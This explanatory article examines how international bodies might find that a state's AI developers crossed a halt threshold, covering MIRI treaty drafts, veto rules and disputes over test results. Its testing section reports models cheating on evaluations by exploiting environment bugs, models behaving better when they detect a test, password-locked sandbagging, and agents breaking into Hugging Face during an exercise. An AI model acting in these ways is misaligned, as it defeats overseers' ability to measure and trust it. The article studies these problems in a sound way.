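# Stalling and vetoing international findings that a state's AI developers crossed a halt threshold

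## What would an international finding that an AI crossed a halt threshold involve?

A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, known as frontier AI. Since about 2023, researchers and campaign groups have drafted international agreements that would require states to stop this work before it produces systems that nobody can control or that could help cause mass harm. Many of the drafts rely on a halt threshold, an agreed level of AI capability or of training computation as a proxy for capability. Crossing the threshold obliges a state to stop specified development.

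A finding is an international body's official decision that a state's AI developers have crossed a halt threshold. The state concerned is the one whose developers have allegedly crossed it, and the assessor is the technical body or team that tests the AI system and reports the result. No international body has ever made such a finding, and as of December 2026 none has a mandate to make one. Any account of the procedure therefore has to draw on both the drafts and the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, whose inspectors have done comparable work for decades.

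### Thresholds on capability and thresholds on computation

A capability threshold is an ability that an AI system must not have. In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Western and Chinese scientists, issued a statement in Beijing. Its signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao. One of the statement's red lines was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.

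A red line against self-copying has the main merit of being close to what its supporters fear. To find that a model had crossed it, an assessor would have to choose tasks that represent self-copying and decide how many successes in how many attempts show that the model can do it. The assessor would also have to work hard at elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and fine-tuning to bring out what a model can do. Without that effort, a strong model can get a low score.

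A computation threshold limits the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published a draft agreement in November 2025 that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some twenty times MIRI's limit. Disputes under such a threshold would be about whether a run took place and how large it was, and hardly at all about how dangerous the resulting model is.

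Drafters often prefer to base thresholds on computation because no one can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. Deep Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described the problem in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). A model's average error falls smoothly as developers add computation, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), but particular skills can appear abruptly. In their example from the GPT-3 family, models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit addition problems right, a model with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

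A capability threshold can only catch a system that already exists, at least in part-trained form, and whose files somebody could copy or steal. A computation threshold can be applied earlier, because a developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before it starts training, and a regulator can ask for the figure in advance. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made this case in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), though they recommended computation as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look, and advised against using it alone to decide what should happen to them.

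With computation as the measure, quarrels over test design, pass marks and elicitation largely fall away, but others remain. Take the sum itself. If a developer runs N chips for t seconds, each with a peak speed of P operations per second, and keeps them busy at an average fraction u of that peak, then the total is

C = N × P × u × t.

Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision that developers usually train with. One thousand of them running for thirty days perform about 1.04 × 10²⁴ operations at 40% of peak, just over the MIRI limit, and about 0.78 × 10²⁴ at 30%, which is under it. Outsiders may be able to count the chips and estimate the running time from a site's power use, but u, the fraction of peak achieved, is recorded in the developer's own logs.

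A finding also depends on which computation is counted. Developers now use a lot of computation after the main training run, on fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, and a run that stops below the limit can resume later under another name. Computation is also only a proxy for capability, and it becomes a less accurate one over time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A state can therefore argue that its model is harmless even though it exceeded the limit, and its critics can argue that a rival's model is dangerous even though it stayed below.

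European law already allows the first of these arguments. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train is presumed to carry systemic risk, which brings extra duties but does not require a halt. The developer may submit evidence that its model is an exception, and the European Commission then accepts or rejects the argument.

Some proposals combine a computation threshold with a judgment of risk. In *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten recommended a treaty in which crossing a computation threshold would trigger close oversight. A network of national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would audit developers above the threshold and could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable.

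### From first evidence to a halt

The drafts propose different institutions, but under most of them a finding would pass through much the same seven steps. The state concerned can act at every step.

1. Signal. Evidence reaches the international body, or another government, that a developer may have crossed the threshold. It might be the company's own report, a whistleblower's account, records of chip purchases or unexpected behaviour in a model on public release. The state concerned has influence even at this point, because its domestic law determines what its companies must report and to whom.

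2. Request for clarification. The body, or a member state, asks the state concerned to explain the evidence. That state can answer in full, answer in part or deny that the evidence warrants a question.

3. Access and testing. The assessor examines the system through a remote connection, a visit to the data centre or a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Under a computation threshold the assessor audits chips and training logs instead. The state concerned can refuse access, narrow it or postpone it, since the machines, the staff and the secrecy laws are all its own.

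4. Technical report. The assessor writes up what it did, what it measured and how sure it is. The state concerned can dispute the method, submit results of its own and demand a re-test, meaning a repeat evaluation.

5. Political decision. Member states, usually through a council, decide whether the report establishes a crossing; this decision is the finding. The state concerned can lobby other members and, depending on the voting rules, may be able to block the finding by itself.

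6. Order to halt. The body specifies what has to stop, which could be one training run, all runs above a certain size, or the use of an existing model inside the company that made it. The state concerned can contest the scope of the order, appeal if the treaty allows it, or give notice that it is leaving the treaty.

7. Check that the state has obeyed. Inspectors confirm that the run has ended and that the chips are idle or doing permitted work. The state concerned again controls the doors, and it can move the work to a site that the inspectors do not know about.

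If the check fails, the remaining step is to refer the finding to a higher body, usually the UN Security Council, for action.

The member states decide what to do with the assessor's measurements, so a sound technical report does not by itself produce a halt. A treaty also needs a default rule for what happens to the disputed development until they decide. The rule could let the developer carry on training until the council votes, or require it to stop as soon as the request for clarification arrives. A few designs shorten the sequence. If a treaty bans all training above a fixed amount of computation, the obligation to stop exists from the day the treaty takes effect, and a finding only establishes that someone has broken it.

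### The position in December 2026

No international body can take a developer through these steps today. The Security Council comes closest, because it can declare a threat to international peace and bind all UN members to measures against it, which in principle could include an order to halt AI development. But no agreement gives the Council a threshold or an assessor, and any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto such a resolution. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding treaty on the subject, opened for signature in 2024 and contains no halt threshold.

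The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its forty members in February 2026, over the objection of the United States. The members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Their job is to assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military domain. They report yearly to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting for governments and other interested parties. The founding resolution requires the report to be relevant to policy without prescribing any.

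The panel can decide what its own report concludes. It could conclude, for instance, that the published evidence shows that current models are capable of a certain kind of cyberattack, and governments could cite that in a dispute. It cannot demand access to a model, declare that a particular state's developers have crossed a line, or order anyone to stop. Of the seven steps, it might contribute to the signal.

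The arrangement between the United States and China has fewer members, but it covers the two countries whose developers a threshold would affect most. It grew out of trade talks that Chinese and American negotiators held in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September 2026. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* cites China's Ministry of Commerce as saying that Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were to establish an AI dialogue and had already held its first session. President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington followed directly. By its end, the two governments had agreed on the dialogue and on a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

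The U.S. and Chinese governments each published a sentence on the agreement, and neither sentence contains a threshold, a test or a duty to stop anything. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted both, and they match almost word for word. In both, the dialogue exists to "exchange views on risks and benefits", and the two countries agree to set up the incident channel. The White House put the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese State Council "in November 2026". The White House also wrote of "super intelligence" where the State Council wrote of AI, although according to the American list of results in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the two leaders agreed to use the American term.

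Statements in November added little detail. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. That is the closest the dialogue has come to the work of an assessor, but exchanging test methods is far from letting the other side run the tests. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

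The next day Trump told reporters that the two of them would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that nobody had announced what the guardrails would be, how the two countries would apply them or when negotiations would take place. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that Bessent, also on 20 November, described an understanding that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. That understanding concerns how armed forces use AI, whereas a halt threshold concerns whether developers may continue building it. The two governments set 27 November for the next formal round of the dialogue, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on 聯合新聞網, the website of Taiwan's *United Daily News*.

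The incident channel is still mostly a plan. As Bessent described it, each government could quickly alert the other when a model from its own country was involved in a serious incident, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thought the likely trigger was an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. As an example of the risk, VOA cited an episode in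 which nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise.

Triolo's notification threshold would concern an event that has already happened and would oblige a government to notify the other side, whereas a model could cross a halt threshold in a laboratory without causing any incident. If the channel works as Bessent described, the warning would also come from the state whose model was involved, so the other side would have no way to open a case. The channel can therefore carry a signal and perhaps a request for clarification, but it cannot decide anything. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship can bear, VOA reported.

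Only the draft agreements would give anyone the power to order a halt. MIRI's draft would start with a coalition around the United States and China, with a technical body to monitor chips and training and a council of member states above it. Scholefield, Martin and Barten would give the network of safety institutes the power to pause. Other proposals leave the institutions undecided. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent figures signed in September 2025, urged governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026, but left negotiators to choose the lines and decide who would judge whether one had been crossed. No government has adopted any of these texts.

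## Who could block a finding, and under which voting rules?

The draft agreement in MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) would let the United States and China each block a finding against any state, including themselves. No other government would have a vote at first.

In this design, the Coalition Technical Body, headed by a Director-General, is the assessor. It sits under an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China. The Council may invite other governments to join its discussions, but they cannot vote.

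The draft provides for two decisions that could serve as a finding, and each power can block either one. The technical body can order a pause if a declared training run shows "worrisome" capabilities or behaviour (Article IV.2e), which is the closest the draft comes to enforcing a capability threshold. If a state appears to have broken the computation limits or any other rule, the Council can determine that it violated the agreement (Article XI.3).

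### The veto clauses

Under the main rules, in Article III.3c, every "proactive" decision of the Council needs consensus. Each Council member can also veto any decision of the technical body, including decisions made under powers the Council delegates to it.

The draft does not define "proactive". A state could argue that a ruling on a violation is reactive and so falls outside the consensus rule. This would help it little, because the draft has no other voting rule for such rulings, and even a majority vote would need both members of a two-member Council. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the Council as acting by "unanimous consensus" and mentions no exception.

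The veto also affects who runs the technical body. The Council appoints the Director-General for four years, renewable once, and both members must agree. A Director-General who pauses an American run in the third year will need Washington's consent in the fourth to serve a second term. But neither power can dismiss the Director-General alone, since a recall also needs consensus.

### A pause order meets a veto

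Suppose an American company plans a run of 6 × 10²³ FLOP. This is between the draft's monitored threshold of 10²² and its ban at 10²⁴, so the run is legal if the company reports it and inspectors from both powers sign. The run would take about seventeen days on a thousand H100 chips working at 40% of peak speed.

On the ninth day the technical body tests a checkpoint, a saved copy of the half-trained model, and finds that it can break into computer systems far better than anyone expected. The Director-General orders a pause. Under Article IV.2e the pause has no time limit and lasts until the body judges it safe to continue. The United States then vetoes the order under Article III.3c, and training resumes. The veto requires no grounds, no support from another state and no Council meeting.

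China can raise a formal concern. The American government then has five days to clarify, by which time more than half of the remaining training is over. If China then asks the Council to find a violation, the Council can do so only if the United States agrees. On ten thousand chips, the whole run would take less than two days and could end before anyone finished testing a checkpoint.

If the company were Chinese, Beijing could also veto the pause. If it were French, France could not, because it has no seat on the Council, but either of the Council's two members could veto the pause on France's behalf.

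The Director-General has one way around the veto, though its legal basis is doubtful. Article III.4d allows the Director-General to change the computation thresholds at once if inaction would pose a security risk. Lowering the ban threshold from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP would make the American run illegal without a pause order. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it, so the United States could end it by withholding its vote.

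The article does not settle whether a new limit set under this power applies to a run that inspectors have already approved, or whether the Director-General could reissue the change on the thirty-first day. It is also unclear whether a Council member could veto the change within the thirty days, because the emergency clause gives a fixed period but the general veto covers all the body's decisions, with no exception for emergencies. MIRI describes the changes as lasting "up to" thirty days, which fits either reading.

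An American veto would stop the official decision, but China could still respond. Article X.4 requires the technical body to pass everything it receives or generates to both powers, unfiltered, so China would have the test results that prompted the pause. Its inspectors could refuse to sign for the next American run. Under Article XII, any party with credible evidence of a dangerous project may also act alone without a prior vote, using force as a last resort.

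### How the default rule changes what a veto does

When a veto blocks a decision, the treaty's default applies. The veto therefore benefits the state that wants to train if training continues by default, but in practice it lets that state's rival block training if the default is to stop. The November draft has both defaults, as the table shows.

| Decision | Article | If the US or China refuses |
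|---|---|---|
| Approve a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | IV.2b | The run does not start |
| Exempt a run above 10²⁴ FLOP as safe | IV.4 | The ban stays |
| Let a run resume after a halt for exceeding a threshold | IV.2g | The run stays halted |
| Pause a run that shows worrying capabilities | IV.2e | The run continues |
| Keep an emergency threshold change beyond thirty days | III.4d | The old threshold returns |
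| Inspect a suspected site at short notice | X.3b | No inspection takes place |
| Determine that a state violated the agreement | XI.3 | No violation goes on record |

The rules differ most between approving a training run and pausing one. Before training starts, an American and a Chinese inspector must both be present at the site and give written approval, and either may withhold it or demand changes. A Chinese inspector can therefore prevent an American run by declining to sign. Once both have signed, the inspector cannot stop the run this way, because the approval clause covers the start of training and the draft does not provide for withdrawing approval later. Yet the most useful evidence about a model, its test results, only becomes available after training has begun.

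Under Scher and colleagues' clauses, a training run that has just alarmed its assessor continues as soon as its host state objects. This is hard to reconcile with their view of the danger. They set the limit low because nobody can predict at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and they regard even a 10% chance of human extinction as unacceptable. On those premises, the run should stay stopped while governments argue.

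There is a case for letting training continue. Article IV.2b does not require an inspector to give reasons, so either power could delay harmless runs for commercial advantage or a trade concession. If a refusal could also stop runs already under way, each state could threaten investments the other had already made. Refusing at the start wastes less because the company has not yet used the computation. Each power also needs the other's signature for its own next run, which should discourage frivolous refusals. This deterrent would be weaker if one power had many more runs to approve than the other.

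Chips could also be built to stop by default. In their notes on withdrawal from the agreement, Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let each of the two powers permanently shut down the other's clusters. They also describe hardware locks that need continuing approval from several parties, so that a chip stops working when one of them no longer renews its licence. They left both out of the draft and kept to milder deterrents. With such locks, a party could stop a run at any stage by refusing to renew, so the host state's veto over a pause order would have little effect.

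Article VII.3 of the draft comes close to making stopping the general default. If the technical body assesses that it cannot verify what a set of chips is doing, their owner must power them off. This rule would apply to a state that expelled the inspectors after a disputed pause. Its government would presumably argue that the assessment is a decision of the technical body and can therefore be vetoed. The draft does not distinguish assessments from decisions, and in a dispute this gap could matter more than any of the numerical thresholds.

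### Voting in one's own case

Articles X to XII cover inspections, disputes and the use of force. Neither they nor Article III bars a party from voting in its own case.

A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection of a suspected site at another party's request. Under Article X it needs consensus in the Council, so the United States or China would have to vote for an inspection of its own site. If it did, it would have to grant access within 24 hours, but the inspected state and the requesting state must both approve the inspectors. The technical body is supposed to keep lists of approved inspectors, which would help only if states approved the names in advance and could not remove them during a dispute. A state without a Council seat could still object to the inspectors, though it could not vote down the inspection.

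In a dispute under Article XI, the complaining state first writes to the state concerned and then asks the Council to help settle it. The Council may ask the technical body for documents, closed technical sessions and recommendations. If it finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, order the state to give up hardware or call for sanctions. MIRI calls the Council a "neutral arbitrator" in this process. When the dispute is between the Council's only two members, each party to the case holds half the votes.

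Barring the accused state from the vote would not fix this while the Council has only two members. If the United States were excluded, China alone would decide whether an American company had broken the rules, and the United States would be unlikely to accept its rival as sole judge. Such a rule works only if enough other members remain to form a credible panel. The draft allows the Council to grow, but its current clauses would also give each new member a veto, which it could use to protect itself or an ally.

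Consensus also lets a state that acts alone block a ruling against it. After any use of force under Article XII, the Council reviews whether the action was necessary and proportionate. If China disabled an American data centre, it could block a ruling that its action was unnecessary or disproportionate. The United States could also have blocked any earlier finding that the data centre should be disabled.

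Under the definitions, development that breaks the training limits without the technical body's authorisation automatically counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove intent. A finding would only have to establish that the training run took place and that it exceeded the limit. A state that can block the inspection can keep both facts in doubt.

### A September draft without vetoes

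Two months earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI had published *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Much of the draft's wording reappears in the November agreement, but the draft's institutions follow those of the chemical weapons body, with a conference of all parties, a secretariat and a council. The permanent members of the UN Security Council hold five of the council's fifteen seats, and the conference elects the other ten members for two-year terms, taking geographic balance into account.

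No member of this council has a veto. A majority approves a challenge inspection. When the Director-General proposes a change to the technical rules, members have 24 hours to seek consensus, and then a majority of those present and voting decides. Appointing or dismissing the Director-General takes two-thirds. For the American run, the United States would have one of fifteen votes, and if all members voted, it would need seven others to vote with it to defeat an inspection.

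The state concerned keeps some protection under the earlier draft, because it may vote in its own case and inspectors still need its approval. The earlier draft makes a finding harder to block than the November text does, but it also makes training easier to start. If the agency has not answered within thirty days of a state reporting a planned run, the run counts as approved. Under the November text, the run could not begin without a signed approval.

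The amendment rules also differ. Under the September text, every party has to accept a change to the main text, so any small state could block one. Under the November text, the Council can amend the agreement by consensus without asking the other parties. The United States and China could then remove the veto over pause orders by themselves if it proved to be a mistake, but both would have to agree.

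### Voting rules in existing bodies

Scher and colleagues say they modelled their Council on the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and their challenge inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention. They did not adopt the voting rules of the IAEA Board or the Convention's council, neither of which gives any member a veto.

Under Article VI of the IAEA's Statute, the Board of Governors sets the size of the budget by a two-thirds majority and decides other questions by a simple majority of those present and voting, unless it votes to add to the two-thirds list. A finding that a state has broken its nuclear safeguards obligations therefore needs only a simple majority, although some accounts give two-thirds as the general rule. Abstentions do not count, so a finding can pass the thirty-five-member Board with well under eighteen votes.

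Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of all Executive Council members vote within twelve hours to stop it. They may do so only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Neither the requesting state nor the state facing inspection takes part in the decision. The November draft instead requires everyone's consent before an inspection can begin, and gives the state facing inspection a vote.

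The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, lies between these designs. Thirty of the fifty-one council members would have to vote for an on-site inspection within 96 hours of the request, so an absence or abstention would have the same effect as a no vote.

Under Article 27(3) of the UN Charter, Security Council decisions on anything other than procedure need nine of fifteen votes and no opposing vote from a permanent member. The article also requires a party to a dispute to abstain, but only from decisions under Chapter VI, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, and under a related provision on regional organisations. An order to halt AI development would come under Chapter VII, on binding measures, so even the state concerned could vote on it. Even under Chapter VI, members have seldom abstained as required since the 1960s.

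| Body | Decision | Votes needed | Can one state block it? | May the state concerned vote? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council, Chapter VII | Impose binding measures | 9 of 15, no permanent member against | Yes, any of five | Yes |
| Security Council, Chapter VI | Recommend a settlement | 9 of 15, no permanent member against | Yes, any of five | No, if it is a party to the dispute |
| IAEA Board | Find a breach of safeguards | Majority of those present and voting, out of 35 | No | Yes, if it has a seat |
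| Chemical weapons council | Stop a challenge inspection | 31 of 41 | No | No |
| Test-ban council (not in force) | Start an on-site inspection | 30 of 51 | No | Yes, if it has a seat |
| September 2025 AI draft | Start a challenge inspection | Majority of 15 | No | Yes, if it has a seat |
| November 2025 AI draft | Start a challenge inspection | Both of 2 | Yes, either | Yes |

The November draft's voting rule is stricter than that of any of these bodies, including the Security Council. A permanent member of the Security Council can abstain and let a resolution pass, but consensus in the draft's two-member Council requires both members to agree. Under the draft, matters could also go to the Security Council, where the United States and China would each have a veto again.

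### Would the great powers stay out without a veto?

Scher and colleagues accept vetoes because they think an agreement without the United States and China would fail, and that the two countries will join only if it suits their security and economic interests. They estimate that an American pause alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years. If those estimates are roughly right, losing either country would do more harm than a weak voting rule.

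So both have to be members. The historical evidence is mixed on whether they also need a veto over decisions about their own developers. The United States and the Soviet Union made the veto a condition of founding the United Nations in 1945. But all five permanent members of the Security Council later joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which none of them can veto an inspection of its own territory or even vote on one.

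The formal voting rule may settle little about who can block an inspection. The United States has no veto in the chemical weapons body in The Hague, but the 1998 law implementing the Convention lets the President refuse an inspection that he determines may threaten national security. China's position in the test-ban negotiations also fits a middle reading. Its negotiators held out for a two-thirds vote to start an inspection, then compromised with the United States on thirty votes out of fifty-one, a threshold that did not let China block an inspection alone.

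These treaties are an imperfect guide to AI. By the 1990s the major military powers had little use for chemical weapons, so they gave up less by opening chemical plants to inspectors than they would by opening their leading AI laboratories today. The IAEA example is also of limited use, because the five recognised nuclear-weapon states accept safeguards on civilian sites only by voluntary offer and so have rarely had reason to fear a majority on its Board.

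The strongest evidence against the draft's reasoning is its own Article IV.2b, under which the United States and China would each let the other's inspector block any sizeable training run on its soil without giving a reason. A government that would sign that clause has already accepted a foreign power's veto over its AI industry, so it is hard to see why it would refuse to join because an international body could pause a run that had produced alarming test results. One possible answer is reciprocity, since each power can respond to a refusal by blocking the other's runs but has no such hold over a Director-General. Another is that a mid-run pause would publicly mark a particular American or Chinese model as dangerous, while a missing signature could be explained as a technical delay.

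Scher and colleagues also defend consensus as protection against pressure to weaken the agreement, since one cautious member could stop the other from raising the thresholds. This is a good argument for requiring consensus to loosen a limit, but not for letting one state cancel a pause. The draft could keep the veto for decisions that permit more training and drop it for decisions that permit less. Only a negotiation could show whether Washington and Beijing would sign such a version.

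## How could a state dispute the test results or withhold what testers need?

A government that has no veto, or would rather not use one in public, can undermine the evidence instead. It can argue that the assessor tested the model badly, or it can keep the assessor from testing the model properly. Both tactics work best against a capability threshold. Bad faith is also hard to prove, because the people who run AI tests openly describe the weaknesses that a stalling government would cite.

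### One test, three results

A treaty might define its threshold by a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by the time a skilled person needs. In June, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks (METR, 2026).

The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task ruled out. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had run on the same agent software. The estimate depended heavily on how the testers scored those attempts.

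| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (the usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

Suppose a treaty set its halt threshold at 40 hours, one person's working week. The usual method puts GPT-5.6 Sol well below the threshold, although the top of the interval just reaches it. If the testers discard the cheating attempts, the estimate is above the threshold, but the interval is so wide that it proves little. If they count cheating as success, the estimate is far above the threshold.

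The state concerned would insist on 11.3 hours, and it could point out that this figure follows the testers' normal practice. A rival could reply that a model able to extract answers from a protected test environment has shown a skill that a treaty on dangerous AI ought to cover. Both arguments are reasonable, and METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

Agreeing on a scoring rule in advance would help less than one might expect, because the testers had a rule and still lost confidence in the result once cheating became common. They also believe the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions affect how often a model cheats, so a state could reasonably ask for another round with different wording.

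METR did conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. That is sensible when the developer cooperates, but in a dispute between Washington and Beijing, the council would be relying on figures from the accused company.

### Faulty questions

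In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems for testing models, that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. A month later OpenAI published an audit in which it reported faulty items in SWE-bench Pro, a test of whether models can do work on real software projects.

Faults in a test can raise or lower a model's score. A wrong answer key marks correct solutions as failures, making the model look weaker than it is, while a question that has leaked into the training data makes it look stronger. A state whose model scored above a threshold therefore has reason to look for leaked questions, and its rivals have reason to look for wrong answer keys.

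To look for either, a government has to see the questions, which testers often keep secret so that developers cannot train on them. Once the state concerned has read them, a high score from its next model means little, so a single dispute can ruin a test that was expensive to write. A neutral panel could read the questions for both sides if the two governments could agree on who was neutral.

### How many runs are enough?

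In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, had Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview attempt a simulated cyberattack ten times. The model finished the attack in three runs and a later checkpoint finished it in six, so the success rate appears to have doubled.

If one version succeeds in three of ten runs and the other in six of ten, the results cannot establish that the second is more able. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 7% to 65% for the first and 26% to 88% for the second, so the two overlap widely. By Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, two equally able versions would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time.

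The number of runs that would separate the two versions follows from a textbook formula. Let p₁ and p₂ be the true success rates and p̄ their average. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, testers need n runs of each version, where

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)².

With p₁ = 0.3 and p₂ = 0.6, this gives about 42 runs of each version, or 84 in all. The testers would need about 50 runs of each to meet the stricter requirement that the two 95% intervals not overlap.

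For a treaty, the more important comparison is between the model and a pass mark. If the threshold were success in more than half of runs, neither of the AISI results would show whether the model had crossed it, because both intervals contain 50%. A model that consistently succeeded in 60% of runs would need over a hundred runs before its whole interval lay above 50%.

A state is right to object that ten runs are too few. But more runs don't have to take much longer, since testers with enough chips can do them at the same time. Asking for more runs becomes a way to stall when the state also controls the chips and will not lend them.

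The two AISI results also came from different versions, so a state could object that the assessor tested a model that no longer exists. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that a model may change so much in the twenty working days before release that the company releases a different version from the one testers received. A developer that updates its model every few weeks could make every report out of date by the time it was delivered. A treaty could prevent this by attaching the result to one sealed set of weights and presuming that later versions are at least as capable unless the developer shows otherwise.

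### Drawing out what a model can do

A state can also dispute how the testers elicited the model's abilities. If the model scores high, the state can say that the testers gave it tools no ordinary user would have, or that their fine-tuning taught it a skill it did not have before. A rival can dispute a low score by saying that the testers did not try hard enough.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained language models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore the full ability without the password. A few examples are unlikely to teach a difficult skill from nothing, so the experiment gives some support to testers who say that fine-tuning reveals abilities a model already has. It also shows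 how much a state can hide by refusing to let testers fine-tune.

Some models detect that they are being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason at length about the evaluation environment, but only because OpenAI let METR read the model's unedited reasoning. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, was concerned that Claude Sonnet 4.5 might have shown a low rate of deceptive behaviour because it detected the test.

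If a model behaves better when it notices a test, a low score is weak evidence that it is safe. This matters most for re-tests. A state unhappy with a high score can request one in the hope of a lower score, and its developers could first train the model to do worse at the tasks that alarmed the assessor. Sealing the weights before the first test would prevent this retraining, but a model that already recognises tests could still behave better during them.

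### What repeated tests do to the odds

If a system has crossed the threshold and each of three tests has a 0.9 probability of confirming this, the probability of a halt is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73 when all three tests must agree. When at least two must agree, it is 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.97.

| Number of tests | Chance of confirming if all must agree | Chance of confirming by majority |
|---|---|---|
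| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| 7 | 0.48 | Above 0.99 |

Under a unanimity rule, every extra test helps the state concerned, and after seven tests the system is more likely than not to escape a finding that it crossed the threshold, even if nobody cheats. A right to unlimited re-tests has the same effect if one favourable result is enough to end the case. If each test took the twenty working days mentioned above and the assessor ran them one after another, seven would take twenty-eight weeks.

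These figures assume that the tests are independent, meaning that a mistake in one doesn't make a mistake in the others more likely. In practice, tests tend to share faults. Three teams that use the same questions will all be misled by the same bad answer key, and a model that recognises one test will probably recognise the next. If the tests always erred together, three would give the same chance as one, 0.9, under either rule.

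In most real cases, the tests' errors would be partly shared and partly independent. Suppose that 5% of the time some common flaw hides the ability from every test, while the remaining errors are independent and each test still detects the ability 90% of the time overall. Three tests would then confirm a real crossing with probability 0.81 if all must agree and 0.94 if a majority is enough. The majority rule still does better, but it misses 6% of real crossings, compared with 3% when all errors are independent. Extra tests help most when a different team designs each one with different tasks.

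A state that asks for a second opinion may still have a good case, because tests also accuse the innocent. Suppose the council thinks beforehand that there is a one in five chance that a model has crossed the threshold, and that a test wrongly reports a crossing in 10% of the models that have not. After one positive result the chance of a real crossing is

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.69.

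A halt at this point would be a mistake 31% of the time. After a second independent positive result the figure falls to about 5%, and after a third to about 0.5%. These numbers are only illustrative, but one re-test is easy to justify and a third is much less so, because the first removes most of the risk of a wrongful halt and each re-test causes about the same delay.

A wrongful halt would force the company to leave its chips idle or find other work for them, and foreign competitors could use the time to catch up. A few such errors would also give every government a reason to distrust the assessor. If the council expects a very strong model, though, it starts from a higher probability of a crossing and needs less confirmation. If that probability is 50%, a single positive result raises it to 90%.

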